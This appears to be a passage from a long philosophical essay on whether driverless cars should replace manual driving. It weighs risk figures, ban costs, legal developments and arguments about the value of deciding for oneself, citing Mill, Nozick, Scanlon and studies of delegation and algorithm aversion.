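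Sparrow and Howard recognise that philosophers will disagree about this. A consequentialist, who judges policies by their overall results, would accept the trade. Someone who thinks each person has claims that benefits to others can't simply outweigh might want to wait until the cars were better than most drivers, or even than the best. Sparrow and Howard don't expect a long wait, because once engineers have built a car that beats the average driver, beating the best driver is a matter of degree.

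### The harm principle

The philosopher William Ratoff argued in 2022 that it would be wrong to mandate driverless cars even if they were safer, cheap and everywhere. He starts from the harm principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which allows the state to coerce people only to prevent harm to others. "Harm" can't cover everything that makes someone worse off, or the state could forbid a woman to divorce her husband because it would break his heart. Ratoff therefore adopts a common reading on which harming someone means violating their rights. The state could then ban manual driving only if it violates somebody's rights.

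Ratoff agrees that people have some right not to face unnecessary risks, where a risk is unnecessary if another activity would bring the same benefits without it. This explains why a man who speeds recklessly through a residential area wrongs the people who live there, even if he hits nobody. But people constantly impose small unnecessary risks on each other. Ratoff could exercise on the treadmill in his garage, and when he runs on the pavement instead he might knock somebody over, yet nobody thinks his run violates anyone's rights. He concludes that people have a right only against *significant* unnecessary risks, those above some threshold.

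Ratoff argues that manual driving stays below the threshold by comparing it with a drive for pleasure. Let *X* be the risk that a manual trip puts on others, and *Y* the smaller risk from a driverless car. Someone who goes for a drive instead of watching television adds a risk of *X*, because watching television endangers nobody. Someone who drives to work instead of taking a driverless car adds only *X* − *Y*. This is less than *X*, so driving to work can't be over the threshold unless the pleasure drive is too. Almost everyone thinks pleasure drives are acceptable, so driving to work must be acceptable as well, and the state may not forbid it. Ratoff objects to a legal ban, but allows that people might still have a moral duty to choose the driverless car.

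He also tries to show how small the risk of a pleasure drive is, but gets the figure wrong. He gives one death per 1.08 million miles, while his own data for the United States in 2014 (32,675 deaths and 3,026 billion miles) come to one death per 93 million miles. He may have misread the rate as it is usually stated, 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles. His figure overstates the risk by a factor of about 86, so the correction helps his argument.

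Bhargava and Berkey can reply to this, because they accept that driving on public roads merely for pleasure is often already wrong. Their position is consistent, but many readers will take it as a reason to doubt their principle rather than to stop driving for pleasure.

A different problem with Ratoff's comparison is that it covers only one trip at a time. Suppose someone drives 20 miles a month for pleasure and 1,000 for everything else. If a driverless car carries about a fifth of the risk, driving those 1,000 miles herself instead of using one adds about 40 times as much risk as going on the pleasure drives instead of staying home. So people can accept the risk of pleasure drives without having to accept the risk of manual driving on every other trip.

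Ratoff also has trouble justifying laws he wants to keep, such as compulsory indicator lights. He says that signalling by hand adds significantly more risk than choosing manual driving over a driverless car, but he gives no figures, and the claim seems unlikely. If hand signals made a driver 10% more likely to crash, they would add a tenth of the normal risk of driving, while choosing to drive manually would add about eight tenths. A risk threshold low enough to justify requiring indicator lights may therefore also justify banning manual driving, and one high enough to protect manual driving would rule out the indicator requirement.

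### Is a sober driver worse than a drunk one?

The drunk-driving comparison can be tested with numbers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes for Waymo's cars, so if the risk of sober manual driving is 1, the risk of a driverless car is 0.19.

Lacey, Kelley-Baker and colleagues studied alcohol and crash risk among drivers in Virginia Beach, Virginia (*Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk*, 2016). For 20 months, research teams went to crashes and measured the alcohol on drivers' breath. A week after each crash, they tested other drivers at the same place and time of day, going in the same direction. They tested more than 3,000 drivers who had crashed and 6,000 who hadn't. After adjusting for age and sex, they estimated that drivers at 0.08, the legal limit in most American states, were 3.93 times as likely to crash as sober drivers. At 0.05, the limit in much of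 Europe, drivers were 2.07 times as likely to crash.

| Choice | Ratio of the two risks | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Driving sober instead of taking a driverless car** | 5.3 | 0.81 |
| **Driving at 0.05 instead of sober** | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| **Driving at 0.08 instead of sober** | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Sober manual driving looks worse than drunk driving if we compare their risks as ratios, but the drunk driver adds more than three times as much risk.

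Added risk seems a better measure than a ratio of the danger a driver poses to other people, because a pedestrian cares how much more likely he is to get hurt. A fivefold increase is hardly worth worrying about if the risk starts at one in a billion, but it is disastrous if the risk starts at one in a hundred, because it then rises to one in twenty.

The ratio also gives odd results as machines improve. If driverless cars became a hundred times safer than sober drivers, the ratio would rise from 5.3 to 100, even though people were driving as before. The added risk would rise only from 0.81 to 0.99. It can never go above 1, so on this measure sober driving never becomes as bad as driving at a blood alcohol level of 0.08, however safe the machines get. Dorf asks whether a ban would be justified if driverless cars were ten, a hundred or a thousand times safer, but the added risk differs very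 little between the three cases.

So "drunk robots" is an exaggeration, at least for one driver on one trip. That doesn't refute the case for a ban, because the law forbids plenty of things that add less risk than driving at 0.08. Many European countries forbid driving at 0.05, though most American states allow it. Driving at 0.05 adds about 1.1, not much more than the 0.81 for choosing to drive at all. A legislature that considered only added risk could reasonably ban manual driving or allow it.

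The inputs are less precise than they look in the table. The 0.19 figure compares the machine with all human drivers, including drunk ones, so it slightly overstates the machine's safety advantage here. In Virginia Beach, alcohol was found in only 5% of the drivers who crashed, so the effect on ordinary crashes is probably small. It could be larger for deaths, since crashes involving drunk drivers accounted for 28% of American road deaths in 2016.

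The argument also depends on the risk to other people, which differs from the risk of a crash. The Insurance Institute's figure includes injuries to people inside the Waymo and crashes that other drivers caused. The Virginia Beach figures cover crashes in general, including those in which a drunk driver hurts only himself.

*Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Compton and Berning, 2015), an earlier research note on the same project, describes a European study that put drivers with a blood alcohol concentration between 0.08 and 0.12 at 5 to 30 times the risk of sober drivers. By ratio, that would make drunk driving look as bad as manual driving or far worse, but the study covered drivers who had themselves been seriously hurt or killed, so its figures mostly measure the danger to the drinker. An earlier study for NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, concluded that drivers somewhat below 0.10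 pose a substantially higher risk to other road users as well as to themselves.

The nearest thing to a measure of the machine's risk to third parties is Waymo's own estimate that its cars have 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Using 0.07 instead of 0.19 for the machine's risk raises the ratio from 5.3 to about 14, but raises the added risk only from 0.81 to 0.93.

### One trip or three trillion miles

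The added risk of manual driving can sound trivial or enormous, depending on how many trips are counted together. At one death per 93 million miles, a 20-mile drive has about a 1 in 4.6 million chance of involving a death. If driverless cars reduced deaths by as much as they seem to reduce injuries, driving those 20 miles manually would add a risk of about 1 in 5.7 million, which most people would ignore.

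The same assumption, applied to all driving in the United States in 2014, gives about 26,000 extra deaths a year. This is an upper-end guess, because the 81% figure covers injuries on city streets. But even a quarter of that would be a very large loss of life.

Ratoff looks at each driver separately and finds that none violates anyone's rights, while Dorf looks at the total across all drivers. They can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether to ban manual driving.

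Looking at drivers one at a time does seem to miss something, because a pedestrian faces the combined risk from everyone who drives past him. Spread over the whole population, 26,000 deaths a year is an annual risk of roughly 1 in 12,000 for each person, although many of those who died would be drivers who had chosen to take it. Laws on exhaust fumes deal with a similar problem. One car's exhaust makes no noticeable difference to anybody's lungs, but governments limit it because there are millions of cars. Müller and Gogoll mention that a single driver is usually responsible when a car injures someone, whereas the causes of pollution are much harder to trace. That makes it easier to blame individual drivers after a crash, but it isn't obvious why it should stop a legislature from considering the total risk beforehand.

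The total also shows why drunk driving is a misleading guide to the stakes. Suppose drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 account for one mile in every hundred. They add far more risk per mile than sober drivers, but sober drivers cover so many more miles that their added risk totals about 27 times as much.

But a total doesn't justify a ban by itself. The same method would also count against late-night trips for ice cream and letting people live far from where they work. Anyone who uses totals also has to include what people would lose from a ban, which is more than the pleasure of driving.

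### What a ban would cost people

The most obvious cost of a ban is money. Bhargava and Berkey say an immediate ban would be unacceptable because many people couldn't afford to replace their cars and would have no way to get to work. Even if a new driverless car cost the same as a new ordinary one, buying it would cost far more than keeping a ten-year-old car that works. They judge cost person by person. An extra five dollars, for example, may be modest on a long road trip but not on a trip to the supermarket.

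People in the countryside would lose most from an early ban. North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that driverless cars could greatly help people in rural states who can't drive because of age or illness and have no public transport. But robotaxi companies have started in large cities, where there are plenty of passengers. A farmer might live under a ban for years before any company found it worthwhile to serve his area, unless the law exempted it or the government paid for the service.

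A ban would also make it harder to travel unobserved. Sparrow and Howard expect driverless cars to generate very detailed data, which they welcome because it will show how safe the cars are. A company could use the same records to find out who visits which clinic or political meeting. Seidman and Gaon (2020), in *A Future without Human Driving*, observed that drivers still had some anonymity in their own cars, because few private cars then had dashboard cameras or tracking devices. But newer manual cars also send data to their makers, so a law limiting what companies may collect would probably protect people better than a right to drive.

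Dependence on a few companies is harder to fix. Waymo can suspend a rider without notice, which matters little as long as she can drive herself or call another taxi. If manual driving were illegal and two or three companies ran all the cars, a suspension could leave her without a car. Sparrow and Howard also note that all cars running the same software effectively have the same driver. A faulty update could therefore stop thousands of cars at once, perhaps during a flood or wildfire, and fewer people would be able to drive instead. The comparison with vaccination fails here because a vaccinated person doesn't need the manufacturer's permission to travel.

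A government could reduce the problem by treating the companies like electricity suppliers, requiring them to serve everybody and giving people they refuse a right of appeal. Any proposal for a ban should probably include similar rules.

### Cheaper ways to save lives

A ban on manual driving is easier to justify if no milder measure would prevent most of the same harm. Lower speed limits are one alternative, and they require no new technology. It would be strange for a government to ban manual driving as an unnecessary risk while keeping speed limits it could safely lower now. Sparrow and Howard see this tension but expect the public to treat the two policies differently, because lower speeds feel like a loss to drivers and self-driving cars feel like an improvement.

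Public transport is another alternative. Bhargava and Berkey say their principle doesn't require anyone to take the bus, because timetables, crowds and longer journeys are often more than a modest burden. That is fair for many trips, but some people live next to a good railway line and drive anyway, and the principle already seems to forbid them from driving. Sparrow and Howard suggest using driverless minibuses to take people to and from stations.

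Governments could also concentrate on the worst drivers. In 2016, crashes involving drunk drivers killed 10,497 people in the United States. Preventing all of those deaths would save fewer lives than a complete switch to driverless cars, which might save about 26,000, but it would leave sober people free to drive. Even without a ban, driverless cars could make it easier to take dangerous drivers off the road. Judges may hesitate to take away a driver's licence if he would lose his job as a result, and they would have less reason to do so if a driverless car could take him to work.

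### Compromises

Most people who favour a ban would not outlaw all manual driving at once. Bhargava and Berkey would ban the production and sale of new manual cars for public roads, but let people keep using their existing ones for some time. Before that, governments could subsidise driverless cars, tax new manual ones, or buy old cars back from their owners. Sparrow and Howard also think a ban on new manual cars is the most that voters would accept. They mention another option, making it illegal to drive manually in a car that can drive itself. Since the average American car was more than 11 years old when they wrote, either rule would leave human drivers on the road for well over a decade.

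Racetracks and private roads are the easiest exception to allow in a ban on manual driving, because the people there have chosen the risk. In *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, Kranak (2020) tries to derive a right to drive from less controversial rights, such as freedom of movement, and finds that he can't. He then justifies the right by its consequences, but limits it to non-public roads because of the risk to non-drivers and the damage to property. This puts him close to the people who want a ban, since the right wouldn't cover ordinary trips such as driving to a relative's house.

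A ban could also start in particular places. Many cities already keep cars out of their centres, and Seidman and Gaon, who favour a gradual ban, think the case is clearer in dense cities than elsewhere. City centres have the most pedestrians to protect, and driverless taxis are easiest to find there. Another option is to reserve some roads or lanes for driverless cars and let people drive on the rest.

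Some people who love driving would accept much stricter licences. The Drive's *We Need An NRA-Type Lobby for Human Driving* calls for difficult, expensive tests, slower cars for beginners and slightly higher speed limits for drivers with professional training. This would keep some of the worst drivers off the road, but also good drivers who couldn't afford the lessons. Seidman and Gaon value driving partly because almost everyone does it. A driving licence is probably the most common licence any government issues, and people of all kinds have to get along on the road. If only the rich could afford to drive, driving would lose that value even if it stayed legal.

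Prices might greatly reduce manual driving without a ban. Sparrow and Howard expect driverless cars to be cheaper to insure, and eventually cheaper to build, because they don't need a steering wheel or pedals. They also expect lawsuits. Someone injured by a human driver could argue that the driver was negligent to take the wheel when the car would have driven better, or could sue the manufacturer for including a steering wheel at all. Insurers would then charge manual drivers even more.

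A government could also charge drivers directly for the risk they add. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, roughly the US Department of Transportation's figure, and driverless cars prevent 81% of deaths, the charge would be about 11 cents a mile, or $2.30 for a 20-mile trip. Counting injuries and damage would raise it, and leaving out the driver's own risk would lower it. Many people would pay that to drive themselves, and those without a strong preference would switch. Pedestrians still wouldn't have agreed to the risk, but they would face less of it, and the money could go towards safer crossings or to people hurt in crashes. While driverless cars are scarce outside a few cities, a charge with exemptions for places they don't serve looks better than a ban.

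### Law and politics in late 2026

No country appears to have banned manual driving on public roads, and no legislature seems close to doing so. Public opinion would make a ban difficult. In a City, University of London survey cited in the North Dakota University System article, only 18% of people were comfortable with driverless cars that were as safe as the average driver. Sixty-one percent wanted them to be much safer than the safest human driver, or never to cause a serious collision. People who set that standard for allowing driverless cars are unlikely to support making them compulsory as soon as they are safer than the average driver.

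Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the human average used in most crash studies. The Act uses this standard to decide which vehicles may drive themselves, and does not ban manual driving.

A ban could also face constitutional obstacles. *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (CleanTechnica, 2020) reports that Udo di Fabio, a former German constitutional judge, said in an interview with Volkswagen that people should be able to decide whether to give up the steering wheel. His opinion, given to a carmaker, is not a court ruling, but it suggests that a German ban would face a legal challenge.

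Some politicians want to require human drivers instead. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person on board heavy driverless lorries, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In New York, state senator Luis Sepulveda wants to require self-driving taxis and other self-driving vehicles for hire to have a human behind the wheel who is engaged in driving. He told Reason's July 2026 opinion column *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People* that he couldn't support something that would put more than 100,000 people out of work almost overnight.

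The column accuses politicians who delay driverless cars of having "blood on their hands". It relies partly on the misleading claim that human error causes 94% of crashes. But better evidence also suggests that Sepulveda's rule would lead to more injuries if driverless taxis performed in New York as they have elsewhere. Sepulveda disputes this, and said he didn't think having a person in the vehicle would be worse than a machine.

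The arguments on both sides of the debate about manual driving count against Sepulveda's proposal. If Sparrow and Howard are right, the state shouldn't require a riskier driver when a safer one is available. If Ratoff is right, it shouldn't forbid a driverless taxi that violates nobody's rights. Sepulveda is concerned about drivers' income, which a legislature could protect more directly. He hinted at one way when he said Waymo should pay for the disruption. A levy on driverless rides could support drivers who lose their work without requiring passengers to ride with them.

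## Is deciding for yourself worth anything if you decide worse?

What people would lose from a ban on manual driving depends on what they want from driving. Someone who wants to make her own decisions may lose something even if the machine would make better ones, and several philosophers have tried to explain what that is.

### Mill's automatons

In *On Liberty*, Mill imagined "automatons in human form" that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try court cases and even say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the people of his own day for these automatons, though he considered those people poor specimens of what human beings could become.

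Mill's argument is narrower than a general objection to automation, because his automatons take the place of people. Almost anyone would agree that a world of busy machines and no people is worse than a world with people. It doesn't follow that people lose anything by living in houses that machines build.

Mill makes two other claims in the same chapter that come closer to that conclusion. One is that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice. He says these powers, like muscles, improve only with use, and that someone who does something because it is customary makes no choice and so gets no practice. Mill was attacking Victorian conformity, but a person who follows software because it is usually right is in much the same position.

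Whether this claim is true depends on how choosing actually affects the chooser. People's judgement might weaken through disuse, or they might get plenty of practice from the decisions they still make. Manual driving may not pass Mill's test. A commuter who takes the same road every morning while thinking about work is acting from habit. If a car drove her and she spent the half hour planning a difficult conversation with her boss, she would probably use more of the faculties on Mill's list.

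Mill's other claim is that anyone with a tolerable amount of common sense and experience does best to live in his own way, simply "because it is his own mode". Even a man whose judgement could not improve any further with practice would lose something if somebody else arranged his life for him. Mill doesn't object to advice, and says it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before, but he wants each person to work out for himself which parts of other people's experience apply to him.

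Mill's support for this second claim is mixed. He says a man can't get boots that fit unless someone makes them to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that a life is harder to fit than a boot. But if fit is what matters, choosing is useful only because the wearer knows where the boot pinches, and a machine that measured his feet more accurately than he can would do just as well. The comparison doesn't support the stricter claim that a life is better for being one's own even when it fits worse.

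### The result machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) tested a similar idea with imaginary machines. The best known gives people any experience they want. A woman floats in a tank while scientists stimulate her brain so that she thinks she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things rather than just feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody made up for them.

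Nozick's *result machine* is a better model for a driverless taxi than his more famous experience machine, because the passenger really does get to her brother's house. The result machine produces in the world whatever result a person would have produced. *The Experience Machine*, from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, explains that the result machine brings about the results of actions that a person only experiences herself doing. If she experienced writing a novel, the novel would exist and people could read it, but she would not have written it.

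Suppose a man wants to cook dinner for his sister, and the result machine produces exactly the meal he would have cooked, including the slightly burnt sauce. His sister eats just as well, so if anything is missing, it must be that he didn't cook the meal himself. Nozick found the most disturbing thing about such machines to be "their living of our lives for us", and suggested that perhaps people want to live actively, which no machine can do for them.

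Turning down the result machine doesn't make the results worse, because the machine only copies what the person would have done. Turning down a driverless car that drives better than its owner does make them worse, so that case is harder. The intuition therefore shows at most that doing something oneself is worth a little when the results are equal, not how much worse a result anyone should accept. Nozick was also asking about whole lives. In a later version, from 1989, he added that he had no objection to plugging in for a while, since a limited dose might be pleasant or even instructive.

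Most people share his reaction to the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers were against plugging in, as were 71% in a 2018 study that used a shorter version of the story. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study seem to have ignored the rules of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

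Others may have preferred the life they already had. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick’s Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* describes a reversed case from the philosopher Lorenzo Buscicchi. A credible source tells you that you are in an experience machine now, and you have no idea what reality is like. You can leave for reality, or stay and forget the conversation. Most people choose to stay, which is odd if they refused to plug in because they value reality so highly. The reversed case has its own weakness, since someone who knows nothing about the world outside has good reason to be cautious about moving there. Still, it makes the original result much weaker evidence that people value reality highly.

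The result machine can be reversed too. Suppose the man learns that a machine has cooked all his dinners for years, each a little better than he would have managed, while he believed he was cooking them himself. If he has it switched off, his dinners will get worse. Attachment to the status quo would lead him to keep the machine, so if he wants it off, he cares about cooking for some other reason. Many people probably would want it off, but partly because they had been deceived, which isn't true of people who use a driverless car.

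Status quo bias is a particular worry with driving, because nearly everyone who has a view on giving it up was raised when people drove their own cars. Children who grow up with driverless cars may not miss manual driving, just as most commuters today don't miss riding a horse to work.

### Three reasons to want a choice

In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon asked the more practical question of why anyone would want outcomes to depend on their choices, and gave three reasons.

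People often get what they want by choosing for themselves. A diner usually knows better than the waiter what she will enjoy, but if she has never tried the restaurant's food, she may do better to let him pick.

Choices also express the person who makes them. Scanlon wanted to choose the pictures on his walls and write his own lectures, even though an art expert or a talented graduate student might do these things better, so that they would reflect his taste and thinking.

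Finally, being allowed to choose is a sign of a person's standing. If adults normally make a decision for themselves, taking it away from one of them suggests that she is incompetent or counts for less than the others.

Better machines weaken only the reason about getting what one wants. How much is left after that varies a great deal from one decision to another:

| | It gets her what she wants | It expresses who she is | It marks her standing |
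|---|---|---|---|
| **Spouse** | Unreliably, since people often choose badly | Strongly | Strongly, where adults choose for themselves |
| **Medical treatment** | Partly: others may predict the effects better, but she knows what matters to her | Often | Strongly |
| **Motorway lane** | Barely, if software chooses as well or better | Barely | Only if other people may choose and she may not |

Choosing a spouse is about the strongest case for deciding for yourself. Suppose a program could predict perfectly which man would make a woman happiest. She might be wise to look at its suggestion, but her husband presumably wants her to have chosen him. Her choice is part of what makes the marriage good, so a machine can't give her the same marriage by choosing for her.

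Medical decisions divide more naturally into estimating the outcomes and choosing between them. Suppose one drug gives a patient a 70% chance of living five years but leaves her constantly exhausted, and another gives her 60% with no side effects (the numbers are invented). Software may estimate those chances better than any doctor, but how much she minds exhaustion is up to her, and she might take the worse odds because she wants to finish a book. Perhaps software could predict her choice as well, but a hospital that gave her that drug without asking would be treating her like a child. She can also ask her doctor to choose, and many patients do.

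Choosing a lane has very little value as self-expression. Some drivers express themselves by weaving through traffic, but mostly in ways that harm other people. Standing matters only in comparison with others. A law that forbade women to choose their own lanes would be an insult, but a law that gave the job to software in every car would insult nobody in particular. Drivers used to being trusted might resent it at first, but Scanlon's point about standing depends on what people in a given society normally decide for themselves, and that can change. Loss of standing is therefore a weak objection to a mandate that covers everybody.

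### Agency and achievement

In *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987), the philosopher Thomas Hurka offers an explanation of why autonomy is valuable that doesn't depend on taste or social standing. He compares someone who picks one good option out of ten with someone who does the same good thing because nothing else is possible. Both get the same result, but the person with ten options has also ruled out the other nine, so she has determined more about the world. If it is good to be an agent, meaning someone who brings things about intentionally, then she has more of that good.

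The importance of the options has to count, as well as their number. A shopper facing fifty kinds of jam isn't more of an agent than a student choosing between medicine and music.

Another limit of Hurka's argument is that it gives a reason not to ban manual driving, but no reason to drive. On Hurka's account, the option to drive is worth having even if a woman never uses it. If she could drive but books a driverless taxi, she has ruled out driving, which she couldn't do if driverless cars were mandatory.

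Gerald Dworkin doubted that extra options are always welcome. In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), he pointed out that choosing takes time and effort, and that people become answerable for things they could once blame on fate. Before prenatal testing, a child's genetic condition was bad luck, but once parents can test for it, other people may hold them responsible. Driverless cars could likewise give drivers more to answer for. Someone who swerves too late today has made an ordinary human mistake, but if she could have used a safer machine, she will also have to explain why she didn't.

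Dworkin concluded that being recognised as the kind of creature that can make choices has value in itself, but having more and more choices does not. This is close to Scanlon's point about standing. A society could respect people in this way while machines made many of their decisions, as long as it still treated them as capable of deciding.

Another argument is about achievement. In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford argues that a person achieves something when she competently brings about a result through a difficult process. Reaching a mountain top on foot can be an achievement, while taking a helicopter there is not, although the view is the same. The result doesn't have to be valuable in itself or as good as someone else's, so a man who spends a month building a plain, slightly uneven table has achieved something that the buyer of a perfect one has not.

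So achievement can make it worth doing something yourself even when a machine would do it better. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation can take this away, leaving workers with good results for which they can't claim much credit. A doctor who confirms a program's correct diagnosis has helped her patient, but she hasn't achieved much if the program did the difficult part.

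This applies to only part of life, because on Bradford's account an achievement must be difficult. Staying in lane for an hour is dull but not difficult for an experienced driver. Driving a rally stage is an achievement, and passing the driving test at the fifth attempt may well be one too. An activity can also remain an achievement after machines become better at it, if people do it for its own sake. Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, but people still play and take pride in winning. A driver who wants that kind of achievement could find it on a racetrack.

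### The case for handing over

Someone who favours delegation can accept nearly all of this. Even if deciding for oneself has non-instrumental value, it is one good among many, and very little of it is at stake in a routine decision. People often ask a friend to order for them, follow a recipe to the letter or let a satnav choose the route without feeling that they have given away part of their lives. The added risk on a 20-mile drive is worth roughly $2.30, and people who wouldn't pay that to drive themselves can't value doing so very highly on that trip.

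Making decisions yourself also takes time and attention. Someone who drives an hour a day for fifty years spends about 18,000 hours at the wheel, as much as nine years of full-time work. If she would rather spend that time with her children or learning Portuguese, giving up driving lets her live more by her own values. For the same reason, Prunkl's Sarah lost no autonomy by asking a friend to do her shopping. Requiring people to make decisions themselves when they find them tedious would be what Sunstein calls choice-requiring paternalism.

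Even if someone greatly enjoys deciding for themselves, that can excuse very little extra risk to other people. Mill himself wants people to develop their individuality only within limits set by the rights and interests of others.

This seems right about any single routine decision but less convincing about a whole life of them. A man who hands over his driving, then his cooking, then the messages he sends his friends and the choice of what he reads can defend each step as minor. At some point Nozick's complaint about machines living people's lives for them describes him fairly well, though it is hard to say when.

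### The destination or the steering wheel

If autonomy means living by your own values, it isn't obvious whether a driver exercises it by choosing to visit a brother or by steering around the bends on the way.

In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) find both ideas in a European Commission expert report on driverless cars. The two philosophers use a framework from the traffic psychologist John Michon that divides driving into three levels. At the strategic level a person decides where to go and by what route. At the tactical level she decides whether to overtake or slow down, and at the operational level she turns the wheel and presses the pedals.

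If autonomy means making the driving decisions, the tactical and operational levels matter, because some decisions at those levels are moral. For example, how much room a driver gives a cyclist shows how much she cares about cyclists. Santoni de Sio and Fossa think this is a reason to prefer cars that share control with the driver. They doubt that choosing settings in advance would be an adequate substitute.

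If autonomy instead means being free to live as one likes with the help of a car, it mostly favours full automation. A blind man or a frail woman of ninety can't share control of a car, so only a fully driverless one lets them travel alone. Other passengers can't read or sleep if they have to be ready to take over. The two philosophers conclude that respect for autonomy supports both partial and full automation, and they hope designers will find ways to ease the conflict.

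Much of the conflict disappears if people can use different kinds of car. A blind man can take a driverless taxi without stopping his neighbour from driving. The conflict returns when a government has to decide whether to ban one kind, or when manufacturers find only one kind worth building.

Their cyclist example also shows a problem with tying autonomy to tactical control. How much room to leave a cyclist is a moral decision, but the cyclist has more at stake in it than the driver. A driver isn't entitled to leave only half a metre, whatever her values. If we set aside decisions that mainly affect other people, the driver is left with choices like a gentle or brisk pace, the scenic road, and a stop at a viewpoint, and a passenger could ask the car for most of these.

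For Matthew Crawford, an American philosopher and motorcycle mechanic, a passenger who only chooses the destination gives up the more interesting part of driving. In *Why We Drive* (2020), he treats driving as a skill that lets people move freely under their own direction. He also admires how drivers on a crowded street read each other's intentions and make room, which he sees as a small everyday form of self-government.

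Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, starts from a similar worry and reaches a much broader conclusion in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*. He argues that people who delegate everything to AI will choose only their ends and never the means. He compares them to a master who depends completely on his slave, because they will have wishes they can't carry out without help.

But what counts as a means depends on the person. One man may cook only to have dinner, while his brother finds cooking the best part of the day and would keep doing it even if a machine could do it for him. Green accepts that depending on a machine is probably worth it in most cases where the machine gives people a new ability. His argument is strongest against delegating everything at once, which few people would want.

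The value Crawford finds in driving is real, but it depends on the road and the driver. A woman who restored her own motorcycle may be living by her deepest values when she rides it over a mountain pass. A nurse driving home from a night shift probably isn't, and for her, autonomy lies in getting home. Neither is mistaken about driving, so a general rule that autonomy requires driving yourself, or that it never does, would be wrong about one of them.

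### What people give up to keep control

Economists have measured how much people will sacrifice to make a decision themselves. The main difficulty is separating wanting control for its own sake from believing that one will decide better.

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz solved this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). They paired participants in Zurich and let one of each pair either choose a project herself or hand the choice to her partner. Whoever chose the project also decided how much costly effort to put in, which set the chance of success. She had to state the minimum effort her partner would have to make for her to let him choose. At exactly that effort, deciding and delegating should have been equally attractive to her.

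Later the experimenters offered her the same two prospects as gambles, with the same chances and payoffs but no decision to make, and asked how much certain money each was worth to her. If she cared only about payoffs, she should have valued them equally. On average, participants valued the gamble that came from delegating about 17% more highly. They had required a better deal before they would give up control, and the extra 17% measures how much they valued control itself. They valued it more when more money was at stake, so people may not be readiest to delegate the decisions where errors do the most damage.

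In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let participants bet either on answering a quiz question correctly themselves or on a partner answering one correctly. They separately asked participants to estimate each person's chance of being right. To maximise their expected earnings based on those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control. Overconfidence can't explain the gap, because the calculation uses each participant's own estimates.

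In both experiments, the alternative was to depend on another person, which people may mind more or less than depending on software. The percentages also come from small sums of money, so they can't be applied directly to injuries. If drivers did value control at a similar rate, they would keep driving when they were slightly worse than the machine and let it drive when they were several times worse, as Waymo's figures suggest the average driver is.

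In a newer survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI before about AI directly. The researchers wrote 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each participant rated one randomly chosen task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

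People were most willing to hand over travel tasks, such as booking a trip (2.40 on average), and communication (2.37). They were least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 32% of the answers were "none". Across all tasks, 16% of answers were "none" and 15% were "the entire amount", so more than two-thirds fell in between.

Trust in the AI was the best predictor of these answers. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with 0.47 points more delegation. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling went with a smaller but real drop of 0.08 points. This suggests that people hold back mainly because they doubt the machine. How much a task affected people's long-term well-being or identity made no detectable difference. That is mildly surprising if choices matter because they express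 who someone is, although the question asked about identity and well-being together.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people to describe in their own words how the AI should do the task. One wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". The researchers see a general preference for such arrangements, and about a quarter of the answers combined help with independent action. But only 8.8% explicitly asked for approval, review or a final say. The question went only to people who wanted the AI to do at least part of the task. All the answers were about imaginary systems, and most respondents already liked AI, so people in general may be more reluctant to delegate.

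### Rejecting the better forecaster

People sometimes refuse a more accurate machine for reasons that have little to do with valuing control. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants predict outcomes, such as how well business students would do, and then bet on either a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human. They had also seen its mistakes, and they lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

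If they were wrong about which forecaster was better, they lost money by mistake rather than giving it up to keep control. Someone who refuses a driverless car after watching a video of one driving into a flooded street may be making a similar mistake about whether the car or a person drives better.

The three researchers tested a way round the problem in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), which asked participants to predict pupils' scores in a standardised test. Only about a third chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust them slightly. Those who could adjust the forecasts also made better predictions, because they relied on the model more. People who could move a forecast by only 2 percentile points were about as willing to use the model as people who could move it by 10.

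So people seem to want some control, but not necessarily much. This helps anyone designing a machine that has to be both accurate and acceptable to its users. It is also a little troubling, because a company could satisfy its customers with a control that does almost nothing. A passenger who can choose between a "relaxed" and a "brisk" ride may feel much happier about it, even though the car still makes all the important decisions.

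### Wanting control and its being worth having

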